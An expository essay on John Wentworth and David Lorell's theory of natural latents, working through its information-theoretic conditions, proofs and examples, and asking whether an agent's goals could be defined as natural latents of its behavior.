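# Defining agents and their goals as natural latents of behavior

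## The problem of saying what an agent is and what it wants

An agent, in the loosest sense, is a system that acts toward some end, and a goal is the end it acts toward. Biologists apply the words to bacteria, economists to firms and markets, and engineers to computer programs. There is no agreed mathematical test for which physical systems are agents or what goals a given agent has. *Natural Latents* (2025), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, sets out a theory that might supply one. Both work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, but their theory concerns concepts in general. A natural latent is a variable that an observer can work out from any one of several parts of the world alone, and once the observer knows it, those parts are independent of one another. The temperature of a gas is the usual example. It is not yet known whether "agent" and "goal"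 are concepts of this kind. If they are, an agent might be able to say something definite in advance about the goals of a successor it builds.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. Receptors in its membrane respond to changes in the concentration of an attractant along its path and, through a chain of reactions inside the cell, alter how soon it next tumbles. Runs tend to last longer while the concentration rises, so the cells gather around a sugar cube dropped into their dish.

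The cells get very little information about the gradient. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, calculated that a cell would need about one bit per second to tell, before each tumble, whether it was heading up or down the gradient. (One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) In shallow gradients, the cells they measured took in roughly a hundredth of that, but still climbed at about 66 percent of the highest speed possible with that little information.

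A physicist with enough computing power could in principle predict all of this molecule by molecule and never mention sugar-seeking. An observer who says that the cells are after sugar can predict where they will end up, whichever corner of the dish the cube lands in, while knowing almost no chemistry. But that observer has assumed the goal rather than derived it from the chemistry. Biologists do the same. Mattingly and colleagues write that "the goal of chemotaxis is to climb chemical gradients", and on that premise they score a cell by its speed up the gradient. Wentworth made a more general version of this complaint in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview. Biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions, but the models they write down are systems of equations with a few feedback loops.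 Nobody has a method for deriving the goals from the equations.

Perhaps talk of goals is only a convenience. Goals are easy to assign, since anyone can write down a quantity that a rock maximizes by lying still. For a goal to be more than a convenient description, there would have to be a reason why other observers, with different instruments and habits of thought, must arrive at the same goal, or why a goal inferred from one stretch of behavior must hold in the next.

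### Working terms

The following definitions are only conventions. A *context* is a situation in which a system acts, including what it can observe and which actions are open to it. An example is a bacterium pointed down a shallow concentration gradient. A *policy* is the full rule for what the system does in each context. For the bacterium, it is roughly "tumble less often while the concentration is rising". The *goal* is what the behavior aims at. Two bacteria can share a goal but differ in policy, for example if one compares concentrations over ten seconds and the other over two. Behavior in only a few contexts can fit several goals.

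A *latent variable* is a variable in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the *observables*, the things somebody does observe. Nearly every everyday concept is latent. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a commentary on Wentworth and Lorell's work, gives the example of a ball. Even one particular ball is latent, because a person senses only light and pressure and infers the ball from them. Goals seem to fit the definition too. An observer sees a bacterium run and tumble and posits a goal to explain its movements. The observables are batches of behavior, such as a cell's tracks in two different dishes, and the goal is a variable in the observer's model. Whether the bacterium has its own model with such a variable is a separate question.

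### Entropy and mutual information

Testing a candidate latent requires measuring how much one variable reveals about another. Information theory provides three quantities for this, all in bits.

The *entropy* of a variable X measures how uncertain an observer is about it: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each value x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

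*Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after an observer learns X. Suppose, in an invented example, that a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands tails 90 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it repeatedly. Before the first flip, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it is. On average, 0.47 bits remain after one flip and about 0.003 bits after ten.

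*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). One flip therefore carries 0.53 bits about which coin is in play. Two flips of the same coin carry 0.32 bits about each other, but only because both depend on which coin it is. Once an observer knows the coin, the first flip doesn't help predict the second. The coin's identity is the latent variable here. Wentworth and Lorell also measure errors in bits, counting a latent as nearly recoverable from an observable when the latent's conditional entropy given that observable is small.

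The bacterium's hundredth of a bit is about as much as an observer would learn about a fair coin flip from a report that is right 56 percent of the time.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can mislead as evidence that a system is pursuing something. A cell's own swimming produces the changes in concentration that it meets, so its movements and its chemical signal share information even if the cell ignores the signal. Mattingly and colleagues therefore had to isolate the information that flows from signal to behavior. Inferring goals from behavior raises the same problem, because a system's movements can correlate with sugar even if the system isn't seeking it.

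Wentworth also uses mutual information as an example of a good definition. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he imagines engineers who build a secure device and check that its stray radio signal has zero correlation with the data inside. A clever adversary can still recover the data from subtler statistics. If the engineers instead ensure zero mutual information, the adversary can't learn anything about the data from the signal, however hard they try. Wentworth wants definitions of "agent" and "goal" that hold up under the same kind of adversarial pressure.

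### What markets show about utility functions

Economists formalize a goal as a utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome. An agent with a utility function picks whatever gives the highest expected score. The usual case for attributing a utility function to a system rests on *coherence theorems*. As these theorems are commonly summarized, a system that doesn't act as if it maximized expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy when an available alternative would have served it better. For example, a person who pays a dollar to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea has lost three dollars and is back with the tea.

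Financial markets were Wentworth's second starting point, alongside bacteria. An efficient market is very hard to extract money from, so by this reasoning it should have a utility function. When he looked for one, he instead found a result in economics on the non-existence of a representative agent. In the AXRP interview, he described traders who together move from 100 shares each of Apple and Google to 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap one stock for the other depends on the path they took, because different paths distribute wealth differently among the traders.

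Wentworth gave no figures, so suppose one trader always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and a second trader does the reverse. If the two are equally rich, the stocks trade one for one. If the first holds five sixths of the wealth, one Apple share costs two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no utility function over total holdings can reproduce both prices. Wentworth attributed the problem to an unstated assumption in the theorems that preferences do not depend on the path.

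The theorems also leave open what the utility function is over, which matters more for defining goals. The tea drinker has no utility function over drinks, but could have one over sequences of drinks, and might value the tour. In a reply under *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth listed what one has to ask before calling a physical system a utility maximizer: "utility over what variables?", in what model those variables are defined, and with respect to what measuring stick, meaning a resource such as money that shows how much the system will give up for what. The theorems don't answer these questions. For *E. coli*, the variable might be the sugar concentration at the cell's surface, the food it absorbs in a lifetime, or the number of its descendants.

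Some critics reject an earlier step in the argument. *There are no coherence theorems* contends that writers on AI safety have been vague about which theorems they mean, and that no theorem states what they claim. Even if a theorem did, someone would first have to choose the variables.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth argues that the choice of variables is constrained. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different minds in one environment will come to use roughly the same concepts. As he described it on AXRP, the hypothesis also includes the claims that these are mostly the concepts humans already use, and that they mostly summarize the information about one piece of the world that is relevant far away from it.

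A gas shows how this could happen without any agreement between minds. Molecules in a box collide chaotically, and each collision magnifies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, the only facts about the starting state that still help with prediction are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. As Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), this holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas.

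The evidence is less direct for richer concepts. Babies learn a word like "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures made of a million black or white dots, and every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples is a possible meaning of the word. Learning the right one by brute elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 examples, so the baby must have had most of the concept before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell add that researchers find human-recognizable concepts inside neural networks and can graft parts of separately trained networks together with some success.

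This is decent evidence of convergence on apples and trees. It is weaker when the minds being compared are language models, which learned mostly from human-written text and could have picked up human concepts from it. A reader commenting on Wentworth's 2025 post also doubted that the hypothesis extends to concepts such as love or humor, which may depend on how a particular mind is built. The concept of a goal may or may not depend on the mind in this way. The evidence from apples and gases doesn't show that different minds would agree on what a given bacterium or machine is trying to do.

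Wentworth studies abstraction in order to understand agents because, as he puts it, "an agent is an abstraction". Theories of agency usually start by drawing a line between the agent and its environment, but physics contains no such line. A cell's membrane can serve as one, but a market has no equivalent, and it is hard to say whether an institution that holds its shares for decades without trading is part of it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth, objected that "agent" is also a word, and that this doesn't oblige anyone to study the philosophy of language to understand agents. Wentworth granted that physicists can define force and pressure cleanly without a general theory of abstraction, and that agency might be similar. But nobody seemed to be finding the definition very quickly, and he expected studying abstraction first to be faster. In the 2023 plan he argued more specifically that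 only certain structures in an environment are natural to treat as things, and that agents are presumably a subset of those, so a theory of things would narrow the search. He had already tried a direct approach, looking for a simple probabilistic model inside a set of equations for *E. coli*, but the problem turned out to be badly underspecified.

### The research programme

Wentworth has reported on this work in yearly posts. The first, *The Plan* (2021), opened with the claim that researchers are "fundamentally confused" about agency. He thought nobody knew how to frame questions such as whether an *E. coli* is an agent, whether it has a utility function or some other kind of goal, and how to find the agents in an arbitrary physical system. Not everyone accepts the premise. *We are confused about agency* gives a probability of about 65 percent that it is simply incorrect to say the field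 lacks even the right concepts to begin.

By the end of 2022, Wentworth had some success computing abstractions in a small image-generating network, but attempts on the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, had basically failed. The mathematics of the time also handled approximation poorly. A theory of real objects has to handle it well, since no two chunks of a warm gas agree exactly on its temperature. Natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell introduced at the end of 2023, largely removed that obstacle. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), the two then spent three to four months on an image editor meant to let users change natural latents inside a network. The editor did not work well, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake because it taught them so little. Their theoretical work that year went better and included a toy coherence theorem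 and a model of human values.

Work in 2023 and 2024 centered on natural latents. In the *2025 Update*, Wentworth reported that the focus had shifted to finding the "next foothold". By his account, the theory explains a good deal about which information matters at a distance, but much less about how to represent that information or what laws connect the resulting variables. The commenter who raised love and humor thought the theory had generalized too fast from a few examples, lumping individual objects together with categories.

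The theorems about natural latents are finished, but much less has been written about how to apply them to agents. No complete definition of "agent" or "goal" as a natural latent has appeared yet. Someone would first have to show that a goal meets the conditions for a natural latent when the parts of the world are batches of one system's behavior. The definition would also need a further condition to distinguish agents from other objects, since a rock's mass also shows up in everything the rock does. And an agent that builds a more capable successor needs to know whether the goal it meant to pass on can still be found in the successor, which may describe the world in quite different variables.

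## Natural latents: the two conditions and what they guarantee

Two observers can agree on every testable prediction and still explain what they observe with different latent (hidden) variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which one observer can be certain that her latent variable is a function of the other's, no matter which latent variable the other observer uses.

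Two observers, Alice and Bob, divide some part of the world into the same two observables, X1 and X2, and assign the same probability to every combination of their values. Each has a latent that fully accounts for the correlation between X1 and X2. They can disagree about everything else, including other observables.

The earlier bag of two oppositely biased coins fits this setup. Let X1 be ten flips of a coin drawn from the bag, and X2 another ten flips of the same coin. Alice's latent is which coin was drawn. Bob's might be which coin was drawn plus the day's weather, or the list of the first ten results. With either latent, he predicts the flips exactly as well as she does.

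### Mediation and redundancy

Write Λ (the Greek capital lambda) for a latent. *Mediation* requires that the observables be independent once an observer knows Λ:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

*Redundancy* requires that each observable alone be enough to work out Λ. For some functions f1 and f2,

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two drawings. One person covers a sheet with random green and purple lines. A friend receives a copy of the green lines only and adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two drawings because someone who knows them learns nothing more about one drawing by looking at the other, and because anyone can see them on either sheet.

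The whole first drawing also mediates, but it isn't redundant, because the friend's sheet doesn't show the first person's purple lines. A single green line is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the drawings also share the other green lines. To meet both conditions, a latent must include everything the drawings share and nothing private to either one.

Real parts of the world rarely meet either condition exactly, so each comes with an error in bits. For mediation, the error is a *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

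D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

This is the average number of bits of evidence for P over Q in data that P generated. Here P is the observer's actual distribution, and Q is what it would be if Λ mediated perfectly. The mediation error is at most m when

D( P(X1, X2, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ) ) ≤ m

With two observables, this divergence equals I(X1;X2|Λ), the information the observables still share after the observer learns Λ. The redundancy error is at most r when each observable leaves at most r bits of uncertainty about the latent, that is, when H(Λ|X1) ≤ r and H(Λ|X2) ≤ r. For the two coins, m is zero and r is about 0.003 bits, the uncertainty that remains after ten flips.

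### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem connects two different latents. If Λ mediates with error m, and some other variable Λ′ is redundant with error r, then Λ nearly determines Λ′:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ m + 2r

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of how a distribution factors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a commentary on their paper, uses entropies instead, and that version is easier to explain in words.

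Suppose Bob knows Λ and wants to know Λ′. If he also saw X1, he would have at most r bits of doubt left, because X1 alone nearly fixes Λ′. His doubt without X1 is therefore at most r plus whatever X1 would have told him. But X1 couldn't have told him much. Given Λ, it carries at most m bits about X2, and X2 fixes all but r bits of Λ′. So X1 can add at most m + r bits about Λ′, and Bob's total doubt is at most m + 2r. In symbols:

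H(Λ′|Λ) = H(Λ′|Λ,X1) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ)

≤ r + I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) ≤ r + m + r

If both errors are zero, Λ fixes Λ′ completely.

Let Λ be a natural latent. Because Λ is redundant, every mediator determines it. This makes Λ the smallest mediator, so any summary of X1 that keeps everything relevant to X2 contains at least the information in Λ. Because Λ also mediates, it determines every redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. If one person sees only X1 and another sees only X2, anything that both can work out for certain is already in Λ. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, so they carry the same information, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

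Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect different minds to share concepts. A mind with little memory that has to predict one part of the world from another should keep the smallest mediator, and a mind that can't rely on any single input should track information that many inputs share. Neither expectation is a theorem, and their example of dogs shows a gap in the memory argument. The general properties of dogs include a typical genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody memorizes. People still think of individual dogs as separate draws from a common kind, and Wentworth and Lorell call it an open question why that is useful.

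### Translation between two observers

Alice gets the guarantee she wanted if her latent is natural. Her latent is then redundant, and Bob's mediates by assumption, so his latent determines hers. In the coin example, Bob's "coin plus weather" contains Alice's coin. His list of ten results also contains it, to within a few thousandths of a bit.

The converse also holds, because of that list. X1 always mediates between X1 and X2, since someone who already knows X1 can't learn anything about it from X2. So Bob is free to use X1 as his latent, however unhelpful it is as an explanation. If Alice wants her latent to be a function of his whatever he picks, it has to be a function of X1. Bob could equally pick X2, so it has to be a function of X2 as well. Those two requirements together are the redundancy condition. Hence, among latents that mediate, only natural ones come with the guarantee. (The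 restriction to mediators matters. Otherwise Alice could pick a constant, which is a function of anything.)

The converse is strong because Bob is allowed to choose a perverse latent. If Alice knew something about how Bob thinks, a weaker condition might be enough, and Wentworth and Lorell claim only that theirs is the most general condition "absent further constraints". Even with the guarantee, Alice may not know the function that turns Bob's latent into hers, or where in Bob's head to find his latent. To talk, they still have to work out which of their words refer to which latents. Bob's latent may also contain a lot of information that Alice's lacks, such as the weather.

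Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to make their concepts last. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and its successor explains everything that connects them, then any natural latent of the old theory over those parts must be a function of the successor's variables. This holds even if nobody has invented the successor yet.

### Coins, gases and the choice of parts

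In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, a third character, Carol, flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. She starts out thinking every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She computes the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The median is nearly redundant, because the batches almost always agree on it. They are likely to disagree only if the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt for roughly 0.06 of the possible biases, where it has about one bit of uncertainty. That suggests an error of around 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058.

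By the theorem, the bias then determines the first batch's median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, the redundancy error needs to be counted only once, which lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Computing the uncertainty directly, which the paper doesn't do, gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is somewhat loose.

The median is a poor natural latent, though. In Carol's model the two batches share about 3.9 bits (again a calculation that is not in the paper), and the median accounts for only 0.94 of them. Coins that land heads 55 percent and 95 percent of the time have the same median, but their batches look very different. The obvious candidate is the bias itself.

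Whether the bias is a natural latent depends on how Carol groups the flips. Wentworth and Lorell show that three single flips have no natural latent. Any candidate would have to be recoverable from the first flip, so it could hold at most one bit, the first flip's result. But that result can't be recovered from the other flips, and knowing it doesn't make them independent of each other. With two batches of 500 flips, either batch gives a decent estimate of the bias, so redundancy roughly holds.

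A weaker form of redundancy avoids batches. It requires only that an observer can recover the latent while ignoring any one observable. A die's bias meets this condition, because any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it. However, the error bounds that Wentworth and Lorell can prove grow with the number of observables, and they are much tighter for two batches of 500 rolls than for 1,000 separate rolls. Batches also help with the usual number of legs on a dog. A single dog may have three legs, so one dog isn't enough to establish the usual number, but two random groups of a thousand dogs will agree on it. For the same reasons, batches of behavior are preferable to single acts when the candidate latent is a goal.

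In a gas, the parts are well-separated chunks that each contain many molecules. Each chunk gives almost the same temperature, and chaotic collisions wipe out any other connection between them. The chunks have to be far apart because adjacent ones interact in ways the temperature doesn't capture, but many different choices of chunks give the same latent.

Choosing quite different parts can change the latent. If someone heats, compresses or adds to the gas, its chunks at any one moment share temperature, pressure and density. Any two of these are enough, because the ideal gas law determines the third. If the gas pushes on a piston with a different gas behind it, the pressures match at equilibrium but the temperatures and densities may not, so only pressure is a natural latent across the two gases. The natural latent of a system is therefore undefined until someone specifies which of its parts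 are the observables.

### When a natural latent exists

For two observables, an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given a deterministic constraint between them. Redundancy supplies the constraint, since it means that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with certainty. Mediation means that the observables are independent given this shared value.

A table can show the joint distribution of X1 and X2, with the values of X1 as rows and those of X2 as columns. An exact natural latent exists if we can reorder the rows and columns so that every possible combination falls into blocks that share no rows or columns, and knowing the row within a block doesn't help predict the column. The natural latent is the label of the block. If the whole table is one such block, X1 and X2 are independent and the latent carries no information.

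Most distributions have no exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates the two conditions to two quantities that information theorists defined in the 1970s. *Gács–Körner common information* is the entropy of the largest variable that two people, each seeing a different observable, can both compute with certainty. *Wyner common information* is the least information about the observables that an exact mediator can carry. The observables' mutual information always lies between these two quantities, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

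They are usually far apart. Suppose X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 is a copy of it that is wrong 10 percent of the time. The two people can't compute anything in common with certainty, so the Gács–Körner quantity is zero. The mutual information is 0.53 bits, and the simplest exact mediator takes 0.87 bits. Very little noise is enough to make the Gács–Körner quantity zero. If X2 is an exact copy except that a fresh coin flip replaces it 1 percent of the time, every combination of values becomes possible and the blocks merge. The Gács–Körner quantity then drops from one bit to zero, while the mutual information drops only to 0.955 bits.

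The approximate conditions are less sensitive to noise. In the 1 percent case, X1 still works as a latent, with no mediation error and a redundancy error of about 0.045 bits. But many systems, like the three coin flips, have no natural latent even approximately.

In a gas, the constraint is conservation of energy, so the state at one time and the state much later must give the same value for the energy. An older result of Wentworth's, *The Telephone Theorem*, gives a more general reason to look for such constraints. It treats the world as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. The players might be successive layers of air between a toaster and a thermometer across the room. Each layer can lose information about the toaster but can't add any, so only perfectly conserved information remains far from the toaster.

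*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states the key step for a chain of variables M0, M1, M2 and so on, where each variable depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it. M1 and M2 carry equal information about M0 exactly when, for every pair of values that can occur together, the value of M1 gives the same probabilities for M0 as the value of M2. An observer can then compute those probabilities from either variable, which makes them a deterministic constraint.

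A critical comment, *Uncharitable Summary*, calls the mathematics "pretty tautological" because information can't shrink forever, so it must level off. That seems fair as a description of the proof. The theorem also doesn't specify how far away is far enough, and the leveling-off can be very slow. It is useful mostly as advice to search among the quantities that a system conserves while everything else about it gets scrambled.

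### Observers who almost agree

The theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. Observers with different data or computing power rarely do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that nearly identical predictions, as measured by KL divergence, don't guarantee nearly identical natural latents.

In the counterexample, someone sends a million random bits down a channel. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost sure that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion. Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, and Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common. Both latents meet the conditions to within roughly a billionth of a bit.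 The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million bits.

Readers disagreed about whether this is a defect. Fifty bits is little next to a million, but it is as much evidence as fifty heads in a row from a supposedly fair coin, and Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds. One commenter pointed out that a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. On that view, the latents behave as they should, and KL divergence is the wrong measure of closeness. That is plausible for this example, but a guarantee about an observer with slightly better predictions still requires the missing theorem.

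One partial repair is to build the latent by *resampling*, which means redrawing each observable at random from its distribution given the others. In the million-bit example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the observables. A general bound of this kind exists, but it gets looser as the number of observables grows.

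Another repair starts from a blend of several models, such as a weighted average of different forecasts of share prices. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) proves that if a latent is approximately natural in the blend whatever the weights, it is approximately natural in each model separately. A latent such as "market conditions" would therefore fail this test if one of the forecasts were pure random noise.

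Wentworth has also pointed to a version of the theory that measures information by the length of computer programs instead of by probabilities. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) introduces it through a customer and a bartender who agree on what counts as "one of those" drinks. Both are Solomonoff inductors, idealized reasoners that consider every program that could have produced their data and favor the short ones. This version doesn't need a shared probability distribution over the observables. But both reasoners must still have the same data, as a reader objected, so it is unclear how much of the original difficulty the change avoids.

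### Latents that no observation settles exactly

The bias of Carol's coin is a real number with endless digits, and no finite number of flips will reveal them all, so strictly the bias fails the redundancy condition. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* (2024) makes the claim only for a die's bias "to reasonable precision", which means rounding it.

The alternative is to relax redundancy. A *stochastic* natural latent only requires that each observable gives little further information about the latent once the other is known, so I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2) must both be small. A *deterministic* natural latent meets the stricter condition that H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) are small, which means the latent can be nearly recovered from either observable alone. For example, pairing a deterministic natural latent with the result of an unrelated coin flip gives a latent that is stochastic but not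 deterministic, because neither observable carries any information about the flip.

Even by this relaxed standard, the bias has an error that larger batches don't remove. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) explains why. A second batch of the same size halves the variance of Carol's estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias however large the batches are. Similarly, if two bell-curve variables are strongly correlated but not identical, no latent can bring all its errors much below a fifth of a bit. Larger batches still make the error smaller relative to the information they share, because that information keeps growing while the half bit stays the same. With only two possible coins in the bag, the error quickly falls to almost nothing. So grouping observables nearly eliminates the error when the latent takes a few distinct values, but only makes it a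 smaller share of the total when the latent varies by degrees.

Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but they give a weaker guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell used them in a March 2025 version of their paper. The theorem for stochastic latents also assumes that the two latents are independent given the observables, and it covers only the information the latents carry about those observables. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

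In one reader's example, cold weather fogs a mirror and raises goosebumps. Given the temperature, the two are independent, but an observer can't infer the exact temperature from either one. If both happen below about the same temperature, an observer can use either one to determine a coarser variable, "cold enough or not". The conjecture was that some such coarser variable always exists.

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published what they thought was a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they went through it hoping to tighten the bound and, after about twenty hours, found a fatal flaw in one step. Nobody could fix the flaw, and Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof. The September 2025 paper didn't depend on the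 proof, since its theorems use only deterministic latents.

The problem has since been settled. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, proved the conjecture in August 2026 after about a month of work with AI models, in the proof-checking language Lean. For any stochastic latent Λ over two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic function Γ of the observables such that

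I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) ]

where C is the same constant for every distribution. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771, and contributors soon cut it to 96. They also showed that no constant below about 1.95 can work, and extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. The proof gives little insight so far. Lorell declined to write it out in prose, calling it "not suitable for even impolite human company".

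A stronger statement, that Γ must mediate at least as well as Λ, is false. Suppose X1 is a fair coin flip, X2 is a noisy copy of it, and Λ reveals X1 one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. Then Λ explains a hundredth of the correlation and has a hundredth of the redundancy error that it would have if it always revealed X1. A deterministic function can't make this partial trade, because it either is constant and explains nothing or incurs the full error.

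The size of the constant matters in practice. For Carol's bias, the errors in the brackets add up to about one bit, so the proven bound for Γ is 96 bits. But a latent that always takes the same value has a total error of 3.9 bits, the information the batches share, so the theorem is of no use to her here. It becomes useful when the stochastic latent is very good. If that latent's total error is a thousandth of a bit, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below a tenth of a bit. Lorell expects the true constant to be between 2 and 5. Even if it is 2, the guarantee for a single coin's bias would be a total error of at most 2 bits, compared with 3.9 for the latent that never varies.

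## A goal as a latent variable of behavior

To apply the two conditions to a goal, let X1 and X2 be one system's behavior in two batches of contexts, and let G be its goal. All three are variables in the model of an observer who knows the contexts in advance but not what the system will do in them. Before watching, the observer is unsure which goal the system has, much as Carol was unsure of her coin's bias. G is a natural latent if, for small errors m and r,

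I(X1;X2|G) ≤ m

H(G|X1) ≤ r and H(G|X2) ≤ r

The first line is mediation and the second is redundancy. If both hold for a bacterium in two dishes, someone who watches only one dish will infer the same goal as someone who watches only the other, and the bacterium's behavior in the two dishes will have nothing else in common.

Nobody seems to have published this definition. It is an interpretation of Wentworth and Lorell's theorems, and the calculations about goals and skill below apply those theorems in ways that don't appear in their work.

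Their closest example to a goal is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one. Suppose that over T steps one component of the system's state almost certainly stays the same, while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. That component is then approximately a natural latent between the state at the start and the state T steps later. A goal could be such a component if it outlasts the system's position, its last meal and what it just saw. The batches would have to be far enough apart that those circumstances don't carry over from one to the next, but close enough that the goal hasn't changed.

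### Two goals and five choices

Suppose a system is equally likely to want A or B, and each of its choices fits its goal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The arithmetic is the same as for the bag of two oppositely biased coins. An observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the goal. On average, 0.469 bits remain after one choice, 0.138 after three and 0.043 after five. Most of the uncertainty left after five choices comes from the roughly 8 percent of cases in which the choices split three to two, where the observer's best guess still has a one in ten chance of being wrong.

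With five choices in each batch, the goal G is a good natural latent. The mediation error is zero because the choices are independent given the goal, so the goal accounts for all of the information the two batches share, about 0.92 bits. The redundancy error is 0.043 bits.

A second observer might make the same predictions about both batches but explain them with a different latent. If that latent mediates exactly, it determines G to within about 0.09 bits (0 + 2 × 0.043), even if the observer has no concept of a goal.

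### Inverse planning

Psychologists were already treating goals as latent variables before anyone wrote about natural latents. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modeled how people work out what someone is after by watching them move. The model assumes that an agent takes a roughly efficient route to its goal. It then runs this assumption backward with Bayes' rule:

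P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The agent takes each available action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where an action's value is higher the easier the goal is to reach afterward. With a high β, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and with a low β, it often doesn't. In a choice between two actions, taking the better one with probability 0.9 corresponds to a β that makes the exponents differ by about 2.2.

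To predict what the agent will do next, the model averages over the goals it might have:

P(new actions | old actions, environment) = Σ P(new actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | old actions, environment)

The sum is over the possible goals. Old actions affect the prediction only through the goal, so mediation is exact, but this is a modeling assumption and not a tested result.

Baker and colleagues tested whether the model's inferences match people's. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze, 17 squares by 9. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each destination was. Over 99 such animations, their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with a version of the model in which the goal can change along the way, but only at 0.82 with a version in which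 it can't. In a second experiment, another sixteen people saw a whole path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations with the same two versions were 0.95 and 0.57.

A much cruder rule, which looks only at the last move and guesses the place it led toward, came close to the best model in both experiments, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91. Either method could easily infer the goal from most of the paths. Their results differed when the last move suited A and B equally and only the earlier moves showed which was the goal. In some mazes, the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, and people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The crude rule rated the two about equally.

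So people seem to combine evidence from a whole path into a judgment about a hidden goal, which gives some support to treating goals as latents in a human observer's model. The result doesn't show whether a different kind of observer would arrive at the same variable, because the experimenters gave both the participants and the models the list of three destinations.

The success of the changing-goal model is also a problem for the definition. In the first experiment, the model fit best with a 25 percent chance of a change after every action. If each new goal is drawn independently of the last, a goal has only about a 6 percent chance of lasting through ten actions, and two batches of behavior more than ten actions apart would share almost no information. Baker and colleagues deliberately included paths that double back, so the figure is weak evidence of how long goals usually last. But it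 shows that the definition needs a timescale, as the Markov chain did.

### What skill does to mediation

The two-goal example works neatly because the goal is the system's only lasting property. Suppose the system also has a fixed speed, either fast or slow with equal probability and independent of its goal, and that every batch shows this speed. The batches are then no longer independent given the goal, because a fast first batch still predicts a fast second one. I(X1;X2|G) is now one bit, so G is no longer a mediator.

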